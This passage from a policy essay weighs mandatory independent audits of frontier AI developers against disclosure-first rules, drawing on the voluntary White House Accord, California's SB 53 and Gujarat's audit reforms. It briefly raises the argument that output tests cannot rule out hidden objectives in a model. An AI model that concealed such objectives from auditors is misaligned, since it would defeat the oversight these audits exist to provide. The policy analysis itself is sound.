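The closest US federal equivalent to mandatory independent assessment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The accord also sets a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls.

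The companies will choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply. Those standards concern internal controls, which may have little to do with whether a published claim is true. Because the Accord is voluntary, the government has few remedies if a company breaks its promise, although a company that falsely advertised an independent audit might face FTC action.

Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. A presidential executive order directs federal agencies to oppose state AI laws that go beyond a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that this could make the California and New York Acts prime targets for a legal challenge. If the challenges succeeded and only the Accord remained, companies would have to hire auditors but would face no specific penalty for misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

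### Disclosure first or audits now

People in this debate disagree mainly about whether governments should require outside checks before auditors and standards have had time to develop. Few oppose such checks altogether.

A Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others argues for starting with disclosure. It says AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 addresses this by making companies produce evidence that governments can use to write better rules later. The report calls the law a critical first step and says California should build up its capacity for independent evaluation. After finishing their work on the report, one contributor joined Anthropic and an adviser joined OpenAI.

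An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the delay was meant to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The final law dropped the audit requirement.

Compulsory audits may also become a formality. If the law requires a certificate before anyone knows how to test for the danger, auditors will check what is easy to check, such as whether a signed policy exists. This concern is more serious if, as Seth and Sankarapu argue, output tests can't rule out hidden objectives, because an auditor might then have no valid way to confirm the most important claim.

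The four experts behind the Californian recommendations, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, want mandatory independent testing and standards set by the state instead of the companies. Brundage and colleagues also favour moving quickly, with AAL-1 as an immediate minimum for frontier developers. MLex (2026) reports that policymakers are increasingly unwilling to let companies assess themselves. It quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

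The strongest reply from supporters of disclosure is that a bad audit can be worse than none. Readers can discount a system card because they know the developer wrote it, but they are less likely to discount a clean report from an independent auditor. An AI audit as unreliable as Gujarat's old environmental audits would make inflated claims more convincing.

But Gujarat is also the best evidence against waiting for the audit industry to mature. Its audit system had been running for 13 years when the experiment began, yet the audits were still very poor until the reforms changed auditors' incentives. More time may give AI auditors better methods, but it won't make them less dependent on their clients. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters.

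Much of the useful auditing work doesn't need mature methods. METR found the missing answer in Anthropic's employee survey by comparing what the company wrote with what its staff had said. An auditor could make the same kind of comparison today for test results, the number of runs and promises in a framework. Perhaps nobody can yet verify a claim that a model has no hidden objectives, and a law should let auditors say so without treating the audit as failed.

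There is therefore a strong case for auditing developers' factual statements and compliance with frameworks now, but a weak case for requiring a pass or fail verdict on a model's overall risk. Illinois has roughly the right scope but lets companies choose their own auditors. California's experts have proposed a fix for that, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026.
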